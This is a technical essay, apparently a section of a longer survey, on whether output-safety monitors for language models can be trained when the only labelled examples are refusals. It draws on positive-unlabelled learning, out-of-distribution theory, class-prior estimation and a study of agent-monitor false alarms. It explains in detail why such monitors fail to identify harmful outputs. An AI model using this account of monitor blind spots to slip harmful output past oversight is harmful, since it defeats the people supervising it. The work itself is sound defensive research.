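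With labelled errors, the problem becomes solvable for every countable collection. The detector sees every statement with a label and raises the alarm when the model produces a statement labelled false. Karbasi and colleagues conclude from this that negative examples are "fundamentally necessary" for automated detection, which is a little stronger than their theorems support. The theorems show that negative examples are enough, and that true statements alone are not enough unless the collection satisfies Angluin's condition. Some other kind of information might also be enough.

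Their detector gives one verdict on a whole model, whereas an output monitor judges single outputs. For single outputs, a complete list of safe text makes success in the limit almost trivial, because the monitor can flag everything that hasn't appeared on the list yet. Every safe output eventually appears and no harmful one ever does, so the monitor's verdict on any particular output is correct from some point on. Nobody would want to use this monitor, though, because it flags every new answer. If the list contained only refusals, it would keep flagging harmless answers forever, because they would never appear.

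### A monitor that never passes harm

A safety team might accept a monitor that sometimes flags safe outputs but never passes harmful ones. Natarajan (1989), in *Some Results on Learning*, worked out when a learner can achieve this from positive examples alone. The learner knows a family of candidate sets that includes the true safe set, and it sees random examples from the true set. It must return a member of the family that lies entirely inside the true set. With probability at least 1 − ε, the part of the true set it misses must have probability at most ε under the distribution of examples. The number of examples it uses may grow only polynomially with 1/ε and the length of the texts.

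The theorem states that this is possible if and only if the family meets two conditions. It must not be too large, in the sense that the logarithm of the number of distinct sets grows polynomially with text length. And it must be closed under intersection, so that whenever two candidate sets overlap, the overlap is a candidate too. The method is to return the smallest candidate that contains all the examples. If the family has 2^d members, then

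(d ln 2 + ln(1/ε)) / ε

examples are enough. For 2^100 candidates and ε = 1%, that is about 7,400, which a busy service could collect quickly.

Closure under intersection is necessary because all the examples may fall in the overlap of two candidate sets. Suppose the family contains only two sets, "refusals and cooking answers" and "refusals and chemistry answers". If all the examples are refusals, the learner can't return either set, because the other might be the true one. Natarajan uses this construction to prove the condition necessary. Training only on refusals recreates it, since refusals belong to every plausible safe set.

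Adding the overlap, "refusals", to the family as a third candidate satisfies the theorem but produces a useless monitor. The learner returns "refusals", and the monitor flags every answer about cooking or chemistry. It still meets the guarantee in full, because it never passes a harmful answer and wrongly flags almost nothing from the distribution that supplied the examples. That distribution contains no harmless answers, so flagging all of them does not count as an error.

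### Theorems on out-of-distribution detection

Research on out-of-distribution detection comes closer to how engineers build one-class detectors. The learner trains on data from one distribution, called in-distribution, and must later flag data from another that it has never seen. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extension of a 2022 paper, Fang, Li and colleagues ask when this is possible. They call a problem learnable if one algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as the training sample grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of distributions considered. One-class detection is the special case in which the training data have a single label.

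Detection from refusals alone is not learnable if refusals and non-refusals can follow any pair of distributions. Overlap between the two is one obstacle, but ruling it out is not enough. Fang and colleagues show that, for detectors built from fully connected neural networks, non-overlapping distributions are learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Text of limited length meets this condition, but with so few assumptions the learner may have to memorise, and in the worst case it needs a number of examples comparable to the number of possible texts.

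Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the standard for learnability by letting the number of examples needed depend on the distributions. Non-overlapping distributions are still unlearnable in general, but any of several further assumptions makes them learnable. One is that every out-of-distribution point lies more than some known distance τ from every in-distribution point. The learner then passes anything within τ of a training example and flags the rest. It never passes an out-of-distribution point, and with enough examples it passes nearly all in-distribution ones. Another sufficient assumption is a limit on how sharply the density of either distribution can change.

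These results help explain why such detectors often do well in practice, as Garov and Chaudhuri suggest. However, there may not be a gap between safe and harmful text. Changing one quantity in a long procedure can make a harmless answer harmful, and how far this moves the answer in feature space depends on the features.

For a monitor trained on refusals, though, the gap is a secondary problem. The theorems assume that the training examples are a random sample of everything the detector should pass. Refusals are not a random sample of all safe outputs, so the guarantees don't apply if the in-distribution data are defined as all safe outputs. The guarantees do hold if the in-distribution data are defined as refusals alone, but then harmless answers are out-of-distribution and flagging them counts as a success. In the invented traffic, a detector that flagged everything out-of-distribution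 would catch all 100 harmful answers and flag all 96,900 harmless ones, for a false alarm rate of 97%.

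## Adding unlabelled outputs when every labelled example is a refusal

Unlabelled outputs include both the harmless answers that a monitor should pass and the few harmful ones that it should catch, and refusals include neither. Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning works very well with unlabelled data when the labelled examples represent the whole safe class, but refusals represent only part of it. When every labelled example is a refusal, the standard PU methods learn to flag everything that isn't a refusal. No other method can reliably do better from the same data unless it makes a further assumption.

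### What the unlabelled outputs add when labelling is random

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, derived the basic result. They take one sample of traffic in which some of the safe outputs carry labels, and they assume that every safe output has the same chance c of getting one, whatever its features x:

P(labelled | safe, x) = c.

This is the random labelling assumption. Harmful outputs never get a label, so an output has one only if it is safe and the labelling process happened to pick it. Therefore

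P(labelled | x) = P(safe | x) × P(labelled | safe, x) = c × P(safe | x).

The team can estimate the left-hand side by training an ordinary classifier to tell labelled outputs from unlabelled ones, which requires no knowledge of harm. Dividing the classifier's estimate by c gives the probability that an output is safe.

Suppose a team picks 3,000 of the 99,900 safe outputs in the invented traffic at random and labels them, so that c is about 0.03. About 3% of recipes then carry a label, and the formula gives recipes a safe probability of 0.03/0.03 = 1. If half the outputs of some other type are harmful, only the safe half can be labelled, so about 1.5% of that type carry a label and the formula gives a safe probability of 0.015/0.03 = 0.5.

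The team also needs to estimate c. Elkan and Noto average the classifier's output over held-out labelled examples, which should all score about c because they are all safe. In a synthetic test where 20% of the positive examples had labels, twenty held-out examples were enough to give an estimate of 0.193.

Another approach trains the monitor directly on an estimate of its risk, meaning its average loss. Let π be the class prior, and let ℓₛ(x) and ℓₕ(x) be the monitor's loss on output x if x is safe and if x is harmful. The risk is

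R = π E_safe[ℓₛ] + (1 − π) E_harmful[ℓₕ].

The last term seems to require harmful examples. But traffic is a mixture of safe and harmful outputs, so subtracting the safe part from the average over all traffic leaves the harmful part:

(1 − π) E_harmful[ℓₕ] = E_traffic[ℓₕ] − π E_safe[ℓₕ].

The team can estimate the first average on the right from the unlabelled outputs and the second from the labelled ones. The resulting risk estimate is unbiased if the team knows π.

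Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, found a weakness in this estimator. The true harmful part can't be negative, but a difference between two sample averages can be, and a flexible network will drive it down by memorising the labelled examples. They trained a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits using 100 labelled and 59,900 unlabelled images. Its estimated risk on the training data kept falling, while its real risk on test data did not. Their correction stops the difference at zero:

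R̂ = π mean_labelled[ℓₛ] + max{0, mean_unlabelled[ℓₕ] − π mean_labelled[ℓₕ]}.

With this change, the network ended with a lower test risk than the same network trained on 100 labelled examples of one class and 50 of the other. Researchers still build on both estimators. For example, *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) adapts them to data where one class is much larger than the other.

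Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, reached a similar result without needing the class prior at all. Write s(x) for the distribution of all safe outputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the detector with the highest detection rate for a given false alarm rate flags the outputs where h(x)/s(x) exceeds some threshold. The learner has no sample from h, but it does have one from the traffic p, and

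p(x)/s(x) = π + (1 − π) h(x)/s(x).

The two ratios rise and fall together whenever π is below 1, so a threshold on one is equivalent to a threshold on the other. The team can therefore test the labelled class against the mixture and get the same detector as if it had tested safe outputs against harmful ones. In one-class detection the user has to guess a reference distribution, but here the unlabelled outputs provide it. The detector can even find harmful answers that look much like safe ones, if there are enough of them to make some region of the traffic denser than expected from the labelled sample.

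These methods need much more data when harm is rare. The guarantee that Blanchard and colleagues prove divides the errors in the test by the share of harmful outputs. That share is 0.001 in the invented traffic, so the errors are multiplied by 1,000. To guarantee a detection rate within 10 percentage points of the best possible, they must total less than 0.0001 before that multiplication. The risk estimator has the same problem. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the harmful part of the risk is at most 0.001, while an average over 3,000 labelled outputs can have a standard error of about 0.009. But a team with random labels can fix this by collecting more data.

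### The same methods with refusals as the labels

Suppose the team labels all 3,000 refusals in the traffic and nothing else. A good classifier will then separate refusals from everything else, which is easy because refusals are so alike. It gives held-out refusals scores close to 1, so the estimate of c is also about 1. Elkan and Noto's two alternative estimators of c give the same result.

Dividing by 1 changes nothing, so refusals keep a safe probability of 1 and everything else keeps 0. The monitor therefore flags all 96,900 harmless answers along with the 100 harmful ones. This is the correct conclusion under the random labelling assumption, because c = 1 means the team has labelled every safe output, so the rest must be harmful.

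A team that only wants to rank outputs for review still has this problem. Elkan and Noto point out that dividing by a constant never changes the order, so ranking doesn't require c. But the ideal classifier here gives all 97,000 non-refusals the same score. A real classifier would break the ties somehow, probably by how much each answer resembles a refusal, which is the same unreliable ranking that a one-class detector produces.

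The risk estimator fails in a more interesting way. Give it the correct class prior, 0.999, and count each mistake as a loss of 1. A monitor that passes refusals and flags everything else makes no mistakes on the labelled examples. It passes 3% of the traffic, so the estimated risk is

0 + 0.03 − 0.999 = −0.969.

This monitor's true risk is +0.969, because it wrongly flags 96,900 of 100,000 outputs. No other monitor has a lower estimated risk, so a team that minimises that estimate will choose this one.

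A strongly negative risk estimate on a large sample at least warns that the labelled examples don't represent their class. The non-negative version removes this warning because it gives an estimate of exactly zero to every monitor that passes all refusals and flags at least 100 other outputs. It doesn't matter which outputs those are, so a monitor that flags 100 harmless recipes gets the same score as a perfect monitor.

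The test of Blanchard and colleagues now compares traffic with refusals:

p(x)/r(x) = 0.030 + 0.969 a(x)/r(x) + 0.001 h(x)/r(x).

This ratio is high wherever refusals are rare, and it gives harmless answers 969 times as much weight as harmful ones. The test is still optimal for detecting non-refusals, but detecting them isn't useful.

The team can't rely on the same data to find out that its monitor is bad, either. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, showed how to recover a classifier's real error rates from PU data. In the present terms,

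share of harmful answers passed = (share of traffic passed − π × share of safe outputs passed) / (1 − π).

Suppose a monitor passes every refusal and flags 2% of traffic, and the team uses the pass rate on refusals as the pass rate on all safe outputs. The formula then gives a pass rate on harmful outputs of (0.98 − 0.999)/0.001 = −19, which corresponds to a detection rate of 2,000%. The formula would be valid if the labelled examples were a random sample of safe outputs, but with harm this rare, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the pass rate on safe outputs would still move the estimated detection rate by about 100 percentage points.

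### Why the harmful answers are not identifiable

These failures could be faults of particular methods. A simple construction rules that out.

We can sort the 97,000 non-refusals into 970 kinds of 100 outputs each. The kinds might include lentil recipes, sorting programs and explanations of compound interest. We can then consider 970 possible worlds, one for each kind, in which that kind is harmful and the other 969 are harmless. Every world has 3,000 refusals, 96,900 harmless answers and 100 harmful ones, as in the invented traffic.

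The refusals are the same in all 970 worlds, and so are the unlabelled outputs, because the worlds differ only in which outputs the safety policy forbids and no label records that. Any training procedure that uses only these data will produce the same monitor in every world. (If the procedure involves chance, the argument applies to the averages.)

Let fₖ be the fraction of kind k that this monitor flags. In the world where kind k is harmful, fₖ is the detection rate. Averaged over all the worlds, the detection rate is

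(f₁ + f₂ + … + f₉₇₀)/970 = (non-refusals flagged)/97,000,

because the kinds are all the same size. A monitor that flags 1% of non-refusals therefore catches 1% of the harm on average, exactly as it would by drawing lots, and about one in 970 of the non-refusals it flags is harmful. It can do better in some worlds only by doing worse in others. To catch at least 90% of the harm in every world, it has to flag at least 90% of every kind, or 87,300 outputs.

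More data won't help, since a sample a thousand times larger would just have a thousand times as many outputs of each kind. Nor will knowing the class prior, which is 0.999 in every world. In terms of distributions, the learner knows p and r, and so it can work out the non-refusal part of the traffic, p(x) − 0.030 r(x). The harmful distribution h could be anything that fits inside this remainder, meaning any distribution for which

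0.001 h(x) ≤ p(x) − 0.030 r(x) for every x.

Whatever is left over then counts as harmless. The line between harmless and harmful answers is therefore not identifiable from refusals and unlabelled outputs.

Nobody would consider the 970 worlds equally likely. People know that a synthesis route for a poison is more dangerous than a lentil recipe, and a pretrained language model may well represent the difference too. If the world in which kind k is harmful has probability wₖ, then the expected detection rate is the sum of wₖfₖ, and a monitor that flags the most suspicious kinds will do better than one that flags kinds at random. But those probabilities have to come from human judgement or from the pretrained model. The proof covers only what the refusals and the unlabelled outputs contribute, so a monitor built on a good language model could still work because of what that model learned in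 pretraining.

The refusals might provide some of this information if they name what they decline. A reply like "I can't help you make explosives" suggests that detailed answers about explosives are harmful, as long as the model refuses roughly what the policy forbids. But a PU learner treats refusals as examples of safe text, so it would count a word that is common in refusals and rare elsewhere as a sign of safety. A method that used the named topics correctly would have to treat them as suspicious, and its first false alarms would probably be harmless answers on those topics, such as the explanation of how fire investigators work.

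Several other assumptions would also break the tie:

- Every kind of safe output has some chance of being labelled, and the team knows that chance. An absence of labels is then evidence of harm.
- The distributions have known shapes. In the earlier one-dimensional example, a team that knew harmless and harmful answers each followed a normal distribution, and that harmful ones were rarer, could eventually locate both from unlabelled traffic. Real text doesn't come with such a formula.
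- The team has at least one labelled harmful answer. In the construction above, where the kinds are given in advance, one is enough to tell which world is the real one.

### Correcting for biased labels

Researchers have long known that labelled examples are often a biased sample, and have developed ways to correct for this. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* sorts the existing methods into those that estimate each example's chance of being labelled and those that make restrictive assumptions about how examples get labelled. It criticises these assumptions as too strong and proposes a more general one.

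Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) take the first approach in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, replacing the constant c with a labelling propensity e(x), the probability that a safe output with features x gets a label. A labelled output with a propensity of 0.25 represents four safe outputs, three of which are probably unlabelled. The method counts it as four safe examples and minus three harmful ones, to cancel the three unlabelled outputs that it counts as harmful. In general, a labelled output counts as 1/e(x) safe examples and 1 − 1/e(x) harmful ones. The resulting risk estimate is unbiased if the propensities are correct.

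The proof of this multiplies e by 1/e, so it holds only if every safe output has a propensity above zero. If the team labels every refusal and nothing else, refusals have a propensity of 1 and harmless answers have a propensity of 0. Each refusal then counts as one safe example and no harmful ones, and there are no labelled harmless answers to reweight. The method therefore treats every unlabelled output as harmful, as the crudest classifier would.

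Guessing a different propensity for harmless answers won't help. Bekker and colleagues show that if the true propensity is e and the guess is ê, the estimated risk is biased by an amount proportional to 1 − e/ê for each safe output. Harmless answers are never labelled here, so e is 0 and this factor is 1 for every guess.

Even a small positive propensity would make the method correct on average. If 1% of harmless answers had labels, each labelled answer would count as 100, so the 969 labelled answers would represent all 96,900. The method would still be short of data, however. In the construction with 970 kinds, about 37% of the harmless kinds would by chance have no label on any of their 100 outputs, leaving about 350 that look just like the harmful kind. Labelling 5% of harmless answers would reduce that number to about six.

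Propensities are usually unknown, and Bekker and colleagues explain why they can't be determined from the data without further assumptions. If any example can have any propensity, an output may lack a label because it is harmful or just because its propensity is low. They suggest assuming that the propensity depends on only a few attributes. The team can then divide the outputs into groups that share those attributes, and random labelling holds within each group. Here the relevant attribute is whether the output is a refusal, so one group consists entirely of labelled outputs, and the other, which contains all the harm, has no labels.

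When dividing the data is impractical, they estimate the classifier and the propensities together with expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between the two until both stop changing. Bekker and Davis (2018) had introduced an EM method for the same problem in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*. On eight datasets, it ranked examples significantly better than methods that assume random labelling. But every positive example in those experiments had a propensity between 0.2 and 0.8, so each had at least a one-in-five chance of being labelled.

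Another proposal assumes that the more an example resembles the other class, the less likely it is to be labelled. Bekker and Davis describe it in their survey and show that, under this assumption, a classifier trained to separate labelled from unlabelled examples still ranks outputs correctly by how likely they are to be safe. The assumption is reasonable for diagnosing disease, where mild cases are often missed, but it doesn't fit data in which only refusals are labelled, because a soup recipe is as plainly safe as any refusal and never gets a label.

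Some methods tolerate a limited bias without modelling it. *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) trains a classifier without the class prior and bounds the extra error if the labelled density stays between c₁ and c₂ times the density of the whole class. In the best case, the extra error is at most the larger of c₂/c₁ − 1 and 1 − c₁/c₂. With refusals as the only labels, c₁ is 0 and there is no bound. Even a mild bias, with c₁ = 0.9 and c₂ = 1.1, allows up to 22 percentage points of extra error, whereas a monitor that never flagged anything would be wrong about only 0.1% of the invented traffic.

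Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, allow the safe class to change completely between training and use. Their method needs two unlabelled pools, one from the new traffic and one from the setting the labelled examples came from. The labelled examples must represent the safe outputs in the original setting, and harmful outputs must look the same in both pools. The method compares the labelled examples with the pool from the original setting to learn what harmful outputs look like, then searches for similar outputs in the new traffic.

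This may be the most promising way to learn from refusals alone. A team could build the unlabelled pool from replies to blatantly harmful requests. If every reply were either a refusal or a harmful answer, the method would be right to treat every non-refusal as harmful. In practice, models also give harmless answers to harmful requests, more often if their developers trained them on safe completions, and the method would learn to treat those as harmful too. The harmful replies in the pool would also have to resemble the harmful answers in ordinary traffic, including those like the pesticide answer that drifts into a synthesis route. The team would again be storing harmful text, although nobody would have to label it. The method also isn't especially accurate, with error rates between about 10% and 38% on ten benchmark datasets.

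The unlabelled sample can be biased as well. No learner can reliably find even a straight-line boundary in a plane from positive examples alone. But *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) proves that adding an imperfect unlabelled sample makes a very wide range of boundaries learnable, namely every family of classifiers with a finite VC dimension (a standard measure of a family's complexity). The sample only has to cover the true traffic adequately, so half of it could, for example, come from an unrelated source.

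Their algorithm looks for a region that contains nearly all the labelled examples and as few unlabelled outputs as possible. It repeats the search on the parts of the data where the earlier answers were unreliable, then takes the overlap of the regions it found. This would help a team whose logs came from a different service. But the theorem still requires the labelled examples to be a random sample of the whole safe class. If they are all refusals, the region with the fewest unlabelled outputs contains only refusals.

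### A test on alarms from agent monitors

Yan and colleagues tried PU learning on a real monitoring problem whose labels have a similar flaw. They wanted to put the agent monitors' false alarms at the top of the reviewers' queue. The learner had several hundred unlabelled alarms and, for each of four combinations of dataset and monitor, 40 records of agent behaviour known to be safe. It then ranked 510 further alarms, of which 239 were false.

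The learner was meant to find false alarms, which are safe records that the monitor flagged. All 40 known-safe records had passed the monitor, so no false alarm could be among the labelled examples. False alarms therefore had a labelling propensity (the chance of being labelled) of zero, as harmless answers do when only refusals are labelled.

To bridge this gap, the method trains a classifier to tell the known-safe records from the alarms, then moves each safe record's features to the nearest point on the boundary between them, so that the record looks more like one the monitor would flag. Training then pushes alarms below these adjusted records in the ranking, giving less weight to alarms that seem likely to be false. The method combines the rankings of three separately trained models by vote and trains a single model on the consensus. Finally, it adjusts the ranking using similarities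 among the alarms.

The table gives the average area under the curve of precision against the share of false alarms found. It also gives the number of false alarms a reviewer would find with time to read only 5% of the queue, or 27 items. The figures for a random order follow from the share of false alarms in each setting.

| Method | Average area | False alarms among the first 27 |
|---|---|---|
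| Random order | about 0.49 | about 13 |
| Non-negative PU estimator | 0.534 | 12.7 |
| EM with labelling propensities | 0.541 | 12 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.577 | 14 |
| PULDA, the best of eight existing PU methods | 0.592 | 17 |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 0.644 | 22.7 |

The new method beat the eight PU methods by between 5.3 and 17.0 percentage points. At the top of the queue, the non-negative estimator found no more false alarms than random order would. The propensity method did no better, as expected when the propensity is zero. The one-class support vector machine, which used only the 40 safe records, had a larger average area than six of the eight PU methods. So adding unlabelled data the standard way can be worse than ignoring it when the labelled examples are unrepresentative.

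Several of the older methods were at a disadvantage because they need the class prior, here the share of alarms that are false, but received a statistic between 1.0% and 2.4% instead. Yan and colleagues say this statistic doesn't estimate the share of false alarms. They also tried values up to eight times higher, which made little difference, but these were all below 20%, while the true shares were 39% or more. Some of the older methods might do better with the correct share.

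A larger test used 4,054 alarms from another benchmark, and 638 of them were false. When only 5% of all the alarms could be reviewed, the new method found 94 false alarms and PULDA found 66, compared with about 32 expected from a random order.

None of this contradicts the proof of non-identifiability, because the method works to the extent that safe behaviour looks similar on both sides of the monitor's boundary, and the unlabelled alarms can't confirm that it does. That assumption is plausible here because the known-safe records and the false alarms both show agents carrying out tasks, sometimes of the same type. Refusals and recipes have much less in common, so moving a refusal's features towards the rest of the traffic would be far more speculative.

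The problem was also easier in other ways. About half of the alarms in the main test were false, so neither class was rare, whereas harmful answers make up 0.1% of the invented traffic. The method also changes only the order in which people review alarms. Yan and colleagues stress that a high rank does not guarantee that an alarm is safe and that the monitor's original decisions stay in force, so a mistake wastes some reviewing time. An output monitor that used a similar ranking to decide which answers to pass would let harmful ones through when it ranked them wrongly.

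## Estimating what share of outputs is safe

Most PU methods need the class prior, the share of safe outputs in the unlabelled traffic. A team can rank outputs without it, but Jain, White and Radivojac explain in *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016) that the team needs the prior to turn a ranking into probabilities, choose a threshold or estimate error rates.

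The prior can't be learned along with the classifier. Chen and colleagues show that minimising the usual PU risk over both gives a prior of 1 and a monitor that passes everything. Trying several priors and keeping the one with the lowest estimated risk gives the same result. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) is an example of current practice. It assumes a known prior and, where the prior is unknown, relies on estimators published between 2015 and 2021.

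If refusals are the labelled class, those estimators would put the safe share of the invented traffic at about 3%, when it is actually 99.9%.

### Many priors fit the same data

Let U be the distribution of unlabelled outputs, P the distribution of the labelled class and N the distribution of everything else. If the labelled examples are a random sample of all safe outputs, then P covers everything safe, N covers everything harmful, and

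U = πP + (1 − π)N,

where π is the class prior. The team has samples from U and P but none from N, so it can move some of P into N without contradicting the data. For any δ between 0 and π,

U = (π − δ)P + (1 − π + δ)N′, where N′ = ((1 − π)N + δP) / (1 − π + δ).

Suppose a monitor can read only the topic of an output, and that 80% of safe outputs are recipes and 20% are about chemistry. If 90% of outputs are safe and all the harmful ones are about chemistry, the traffic is 72% recipes and 28% chemistry. The traffic would be the same if 80% of outputs were safe and 40% of the harmful ones were recipes, so no amount of this data can show which is true.

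The data do set an upper limit on π. If πP were larger than U anywhere, N would have to be negative there. The largest share of P that fits inside U is therefore the lowest value, or infimum, of the ratio between them:

κ = inf U(x)/P(x), taken over outputs x that P can produce.

In the example, the ratio is 0.72/0.80 = 0.9 for recipes and 0.28/0.20 = 1.4 for chemistry, so κ is 0.9 and any prior from 0 to 0.9 fits the data. Most estimators return κ as their estimate of π. To see when that is correct, we can divide the equation for U by P and take the infimum of both sides:

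κ = π + (1 − π)β, where β = inf N(x)/P(x).

Here β is the largest share of N that could consist of draws from P. The estimate κ is too high by (1 − π)β, so if some outputs are harmful, it equals π only when β is zero. Yao, Liu and colleagues derive this bias in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* (2020).

### Irreducibility and two stronger conditions

Blanchard and colleagues introduced the condition that β is zero, now known as irreducibility. It means the harmful distribution isn't a mixture containing the safe distribution. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) gives an equivalent condition, which is that some outputs are certain to be safe, or that the chance an output is safe gets as close to 1 as we like.

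A stronger condition requires an anchor set, a region that contains a positive share of the safe outputs and no harmful ones. Separability is stronger still. Here it means that safe and harmful outputs don't overlap, so every kind of output is either always safe or always harmful.

In the table below, safe outputs are 60% recipes and 40% chemistry explanations, and π is 0.9. Only the harmful answers change from row to row.

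| Harmful answers | Separable? | Anchor set? | Irreducible? | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% synthesis routes | yes | yes | yes | 0.90 |
| 50% chemistry explanations, 50% synthesis routes | no | yes (recipes) | yes | 0.90 |
| 30% recipes, 20% chemistry explanations, 50% synthesis routes | no | no | no | 0.95 |

In the last row, half of the harmful distribution is an exact copy of the safe one, so β is 0.5 and the estimate is too high by 0.05.

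Elkan and Noto's estimator averages a classifier's scores over held-out labelled examples. As Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016) note in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, it is correct only for separable classes, even with unlimited data, so an anchor set is not enough. In the middle row of the table, it would give about 0.946 instead of 0.9 because chemistry explanations are sometimes harmful, which lowers the average score.

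Irreducibility and the anchor-set condition are equivalent when there are finitely many kinds of output, but they can differ when there are infinitely many. Suppose a safe answer has k paragraphs with probability 1/2ᵏ, and a harmful answer has k paragraphs with probability 2/3ᵏ. Both classes include answers of every length, so there is no anchor set. But the probability that an answer is safe approaches 1 as its length grows, so β is zero. To get a nearly correct estimate, the team needs very long answers, which are rare. Answers of ten or more paragraphs make up only 0.2% of safe outputs, and they are still 2.6% as common among harmful answers as among safe ones.

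Two normal distributions with different means also overlap everywhere. According to *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013), irreducibility still holds if the labelled distribution's variance is at least as large as the other's. If it is smaller, irreducibility fails, although the resulting bias can be tiny when the means are far apart.

A team has no sample from N, as Yao and colleagues point out, so it can't check irreducibility from its data and has to rely on what it knows about the problem. Zhu and colleagues describe a case in nuclear detection where the condition fails. Background radiation produces gamma rays at all the same energies as the target source, so no energy reading is certain to come from the source. In their marketing example, no set of customer characteristics makes a purchase certain.

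Irreducibility is much more plausible for a monitor with a representative sample of safe outputs, because some outputs, such as ordinary lentil soup recipes, are almost certainly safe, provided the monitor's features distinguish them from harmful text. The condition could easily fail for a monitor that read only the length of an output.

When harm is rare, a violation barely changes the estimated safe share but can badly distort the estimated harmful share, which becomes (1 − π)(1 − β). In the invented traffic, a β of 0.5 would raise the estimated safe share from 99.9% to 99.95% and halve the estimated harmful share from 0.1% to 0.05%.

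### The estimate when the labels are refusals

If the labelled examples are all refusals, P becomes the distribution of refusals, r, and N becomes the distribution of all other outputs, harmless and harmful:

U = 0.03 r + 0.97 N.

If no other output resembles a refusal, U/r is 0.03 wherever refusals occur, so the estimate approaches 3% as the samples grow, while the true safe share is 99.9%. The team would conclude that 97,000 of the 100,000 outputs are harmful, when only 100 are.

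Irreducibility, the anchor-set condition and separability all hold in this case, because refusals and other outputs don't overlap. The 3% is a correct estimate of the share of refusals. But irreducibility only limits the overlap between the labelled class and everything else. It doesn't guarantee that the labelled class includes all safe outputs.

The labelling propensity e(x), the chance that a safe output gets a label, shows how far off the estimate will be. Bekker and Davis write the labelled distribution as e(x)/c times the distribution of all safe outputs, where c is the average propensity. Using this distribution in place of P gives

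κ = πc / e_max,

where e_max is the highest propensity, provided that outputs with that propensity are never harmful. Under random labelling, every propensity equals c, so κ equals π. When the team labels every refusal and nothing else, e_max is 1 and πc is the share of traffic with labels, which is 3%.

The estimate would rise to 4% if 1,000 harmless answers had the same distribution of features as refusals. It would fall to zero if the team collected its refusals with specially written harmful prompts and 5% of those refusals were about a topic that never comes up in ordinary traffic. U/r would be zero for that 5%, so the infimum would be zero too. The estimate depends on whichever part of the labelled sample is rarest in the traffic, relative to its share of the sample.

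### What a wrong prior does to the monitor

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, propose a training method called CVIR that makes the effect of a wrong prior easy to see. In each round, CVIR ranks the unlabelled outputs by how much they resemble the labelled class, drops the top fraction π as probably safe, and trains the classifier to flag the rest.

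With a prior of 3%, CVIR drops the 3,000 refusals and trains the monitor to flag the other 97,000 outputs, including all 96,900 harmless answers.

The usual checks would not reveal the mistake. With the true prior, the unbiased risk estimate for this monitor was −0.969, which at least served as a warning. With the estimated prior it becomes

0 + 0.03 − 0.03 = 0,

the score of a perfect monitor. The table shows what the formulas of Jain and colleagues for recovering true performance would give with the wrong prior, if the monitor gives all refusals one score and everything else a higher one.

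| | Calculated with a prior of 3% | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic that is harmful | 97% | 0.1% |
| False alarm rate | 0% | 97% |
| Detection rate | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 100% | 0.1% |
| AUROC | 1 | about 0.52 |

A sensible team would reject the estimate that 97% of ordinary traffic is harmful. It might use a figure from another source instead, perhaps even the correct one, which is that 99.9% is safe. CVIR would then drop the 99,900 outputs most like refusals and train the monitor to flag the other 100, which might be long computer programs or poems. The correct figure would stop the monitor from flagging almost everything, but it wouldn't help the monitor find the 100 harmful outputs.

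Chen and colleagues avoid the prior, but that doesn't solve the problem either. Their method assumes random labelling and a set of outputs that are certainly safe. They describe the second assumption as a strong variant of irreducibility. With refusals as labels, the method's ideal classifier would still treat every other output as harmful.

### How the estimators work

Several estimators search for the lowest value of U/P directly. They first train a classifier to separate labelled from unlabelled outputs, which reduces each output to a single score. Jain and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this step preserves the class prior as long as the scores rank outputs correctly, even if they aren't accurate probabilities.

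The ROC-slope method plots the share of unlabelled outputs that the classifier flags against the share of labelled outputs that it flags. Near the right-hand end of the curve, the classifier flags almost everything, and the few outputs it still passes are those most like the labelled class. The slope there is the share of unlabelled outputs that are of this kind divided by the share of labelled outputs that are. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) show in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* that the slope of the best possible curve at this end is exactly κ. A real curve has very few examples near its end, so a practical version draws straight lines from points on the curve to its top right corner and takes the smallest slope. This works if the classifier is exact, but Ramaswamy and colleagues say that the effect of classifier errors is not clearly understood.

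Best-bin estimation, which Garg and colleagues introduced, uses a similar ratio on held-out data. For each threshold, it divides the share of unlabelled outputs scoring above it by the share of labelled outputs scoring above it. A very small bin can have a low ratio by luck, so the method picks the threshold with the lowest upper confidence limit instead of the lowest ratio. It gives the right answer in the limit if some bin contains labelled-class outputs and nothing else. If harmful answers leak into the chosen bin, the estimate rises by

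(1 − π) × (share of harmful answers in the bin) / (share of safe outputs in the bin).

The kernel method of Ramaswamy and colleagues doesn't need a classifier. It represents each distribution by the average of its examples' feature vectors in the space defined by a kernel. For each candidate prior, it subtracts that share of P from U and rescales the remainder. If the candidate is no larger than κ, the remainder is a valid distribution. If the candidate is too large, some of the remainder is negative, and its average moves away from any average that real outputs could produce. The method measures this distance, and its estimate is the candidate at which the distance starts to grow quickly. The guarantee requires a separability condition adapted to kernels, which is close to the anchor-set condition and weaker than having no overlap. Under this condition, the kernel's space must contain a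 function whose average is near the function's minimum for harmful answers and clearly higher for safe ones.

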